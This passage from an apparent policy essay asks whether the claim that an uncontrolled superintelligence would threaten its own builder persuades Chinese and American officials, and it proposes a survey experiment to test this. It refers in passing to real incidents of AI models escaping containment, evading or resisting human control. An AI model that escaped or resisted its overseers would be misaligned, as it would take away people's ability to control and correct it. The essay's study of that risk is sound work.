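Foreigners can make the argument more credible by telling their own government the same thing. Some have proposed equal limits for the United States and China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) acknowledges that an American pause might last only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and proposes that the two countries stop together, with verification. It expects most other countries to join once they understand the risks. That may be optimistic, since a government can understand a danger and still fear its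 rivals more.

### The same argument in Washington

The fullest American version of the self-threat argument is addressed to people who want the United States to win. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, accept for the sake of argument that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. They then show what follows:

1. A system that gives its owner this advantage can defeat any army in the world.
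2. If its owner loses control of it, it can also defeat the owner's army, so it threatens the survival of the state that built it.
3. The advantage would be decisive only if the system's abilities grew very quickly. With slower growth, rivals would have time to catch up, steal the technology or attack.
4. Very quick growth is also the situation in which engineers have the least time to develop methods of control, and a race encourages them to spend less effort on it.

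Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who considers superintelligence valuable enough to race for must also consider it dangerous enough to fear. They do not estimate how likely loss of control is. Their argument works against the strongest advocates of a race, but not against someone who expects AI to improve gradually and give each country a modest military benefit. It also doesn't prove that the builder would suffer more than others, because they say losing control would endanger "all humanity" as well.

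American officials also have a counterpart to the fear for party rule. Even a superintelligence that obeyed its owners would give a few people in one company or agency a decisive advantage over the rest of the country, and would make a successful coup far more likely. An American official who cares about the constitution therefore has a reason to worry even if the United States builds superintelligence first. If concern for the political system makes the argument persuasive in Beijing, the argument should have some force in Washington too.

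So far, American fears for democracy have mostly focused on China. An article in Small Wars Journal (2026) argues that the United States must win the race with an AI based on democratic values, because the Communist Party would export an AI built to keep the Party in control. The article turns to AGI as a problem that both countries share only after making this case. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection commissioned with the RAND research organization, is more open, with contributors debating whether the greater danger comes from the race itself or from the uncertain period before anyone builds AGI.

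The same preference was obvious in 2023 when Musk described his warning to two members of Congress. According to NBC San Diego, the three spent much of the conversation on the threat of China getting ahead in AI and a possible conflict over Taiwan. Musk said China was on "team humanity". Mike Gallagher, a Republican who led a House committee on China, replied that he saw the party as more on "Team Genocidal Communism", Edgerton reported. Gallagher questioned whether Beijing would be a constructive partner, but that is separate from whether an uncontrolled AI would also threaten the United States.

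*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) traces how this view became policy. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The Trump administration has since promised to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the AI race. Rendall and colleagues conclude that the administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would pursue the goals its makers intend.

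They also doubt that the race is as real as Washington believes. China does not talk or behave in public as if it were trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, and the United States has allowed Nvidia to sell some advanced chips to China. American technology companies, which benefit from a race, do much of the lobbying for one. But sceptics of a pause can point to Alibaba, whose chief executive has announced a roadmap to superintelligence and more than $53 billion of investment. Roussel and colleagues cite the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, for this example.

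Another American reply is that the danger is a reason to hurry. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a country with a comfortable lead could slow down at the critical moment and use the time to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues object that this assumes both that China would not attack first and that Washington would choose to use its lead for safety. A Chinese strategist could make Aschenbrenner's argument just as easily, and it would have the same weaknesses.

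### The two capitals on the three tests

By late 2026, Beijing was ahead of Washington in naming loss of control over AI as a danger and slightly ahead in writing it into official guidance, but it had done no more than Washington to change what developers build.

| Test | Beijing | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Named by the leadership | Yes, as a danger to humanity or to orderly development, but not to party rule | Mostly dismissed by the president |
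| Written into rules | In voluntary guidance; the detailed binding rules concern content | The White House has been removing rules |
| Changes what developers build | Little sign that government concern has done this | Some voluntary steps by companies |

Xi's January 2026 warning to party leaders was public in some form months before *Qiushi* printed his text. In early February, The Star's *Move fast, but obey the rules* (2026), citing state media, reported that he had said China must not let AI "spiral out of control". By September, Trump was calling such fears a hoax. Neither leader has said publicly that an uncontrolled AI would first bring down the government that built it.

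Beijing has more official text on loss of control over AI than Washington, where Trump has rescinded Biden's AI order and opposed new limits. But TC260's framework is voluntary and the amended Cybersecurity Law covers AI only in general terms, so Chinese developers have no specific duty to prevent loss of control.

Moonshot's stronger container for its agents solved an engineering problem, and Alvin Wang Graylin expects proposals about loss of control to win little support in China. Anthropic's decision to admit outside evaluators responds more directly to the danger of losing control. But the company made that decision voluntarily, so it is weak evidence of how the American government has received the argument.

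The first two results fit the claim that fear for party rule makes Beijing more receptive, but changes over time make that explanation less convincing. In the spring of 2024, Siddiqui and colleagues found that Americans discussed models evading human control much more than Chinese sources did. Two years later, the Chinese leadership was more willing to name the danger and the White House less so. Neither country's political system changed in that time, so fear for party rule cannot by itself explain the reversal. More capable Chinese models, a series of escapes and a new American president are better explanations, though fear for party rule may have made Chinese officials pay more attention once the incidents began.

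### What a survey would have to ask

Opinion polls show that many Americans would accept restraint. Roussel and colleagues report that 64 percent of respondents believed nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. The figure comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a ban, but a Reuters/Ipsos poll supported the finding. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 43 percent were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction, and about 60 percent supported a six-month pause in AI development.

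These polls measure what people want and fear, not which argument persuades them. None of them compares a threat to humanity with a threat to the respondent's own government, and they cannot show what Chinese officials think. The claim that officials in Beijing are more persuaded by a threat to their own government needs to be tested directly.

Researchers could give similar people in both countries a short briefing on the same real incidents of AI resisting control. They would randomly assign each person one of four endings:

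- no further argument;
- a warning that uncontrolled AI could harm all humanity;
- a warning that it would first disable the government of the country that built it;
- a warning that a foreign enemy could use AI against that government.

Participants would then say whether their country should delay its most capable model by six months if the rival carried on, and whether it should if the rival agreed to the same delay. They would also answer a question about stricter control of online content. Researchers could also vary whether the briefing came from a Chinese or an American scientist, to measure how much the scientist's nationality affects the answers.

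In each country, the study would measure how much more the warning about one's own government raises support for a delay than the warning about humanity does. The main result is how much larger that gap is in China than in the United States. If the gap were 15 percentage points in China and 5 in the United States, the argument would have an extra effect of 10 points in China. If support is near 50 percent to begin with, a study would need about 800 people for each warning in each country, or roughly 3,100 in all, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size.

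No researcher could recruit that many senior officials. They could more realistically recruit trainee officials, think-tank staff and congressional aides, along with a larger sample of the public. In China the wording would also be a problem, since few institutions would distribute a text about the fall of the party. Researchers could refer to risks to "political security" instead, but they would have to expect guarded answers.

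One way to protect respondents is to give them a list of statements and ask only how many they agree with. A random half of the respondents would see one extra, sensitive statement. The difference between the two groups' average counts gives the share who agree with that statement, without revealing any individual's answer. But this method needs an even larger sample.

Tegmark's theory predicts that the warning about the government would make Chinese participants more willing to delay a powerful model, even if the Americans carried on. If the warning only made them want more censorship, that result would favor Schaefer's prediction over Tegmark's.
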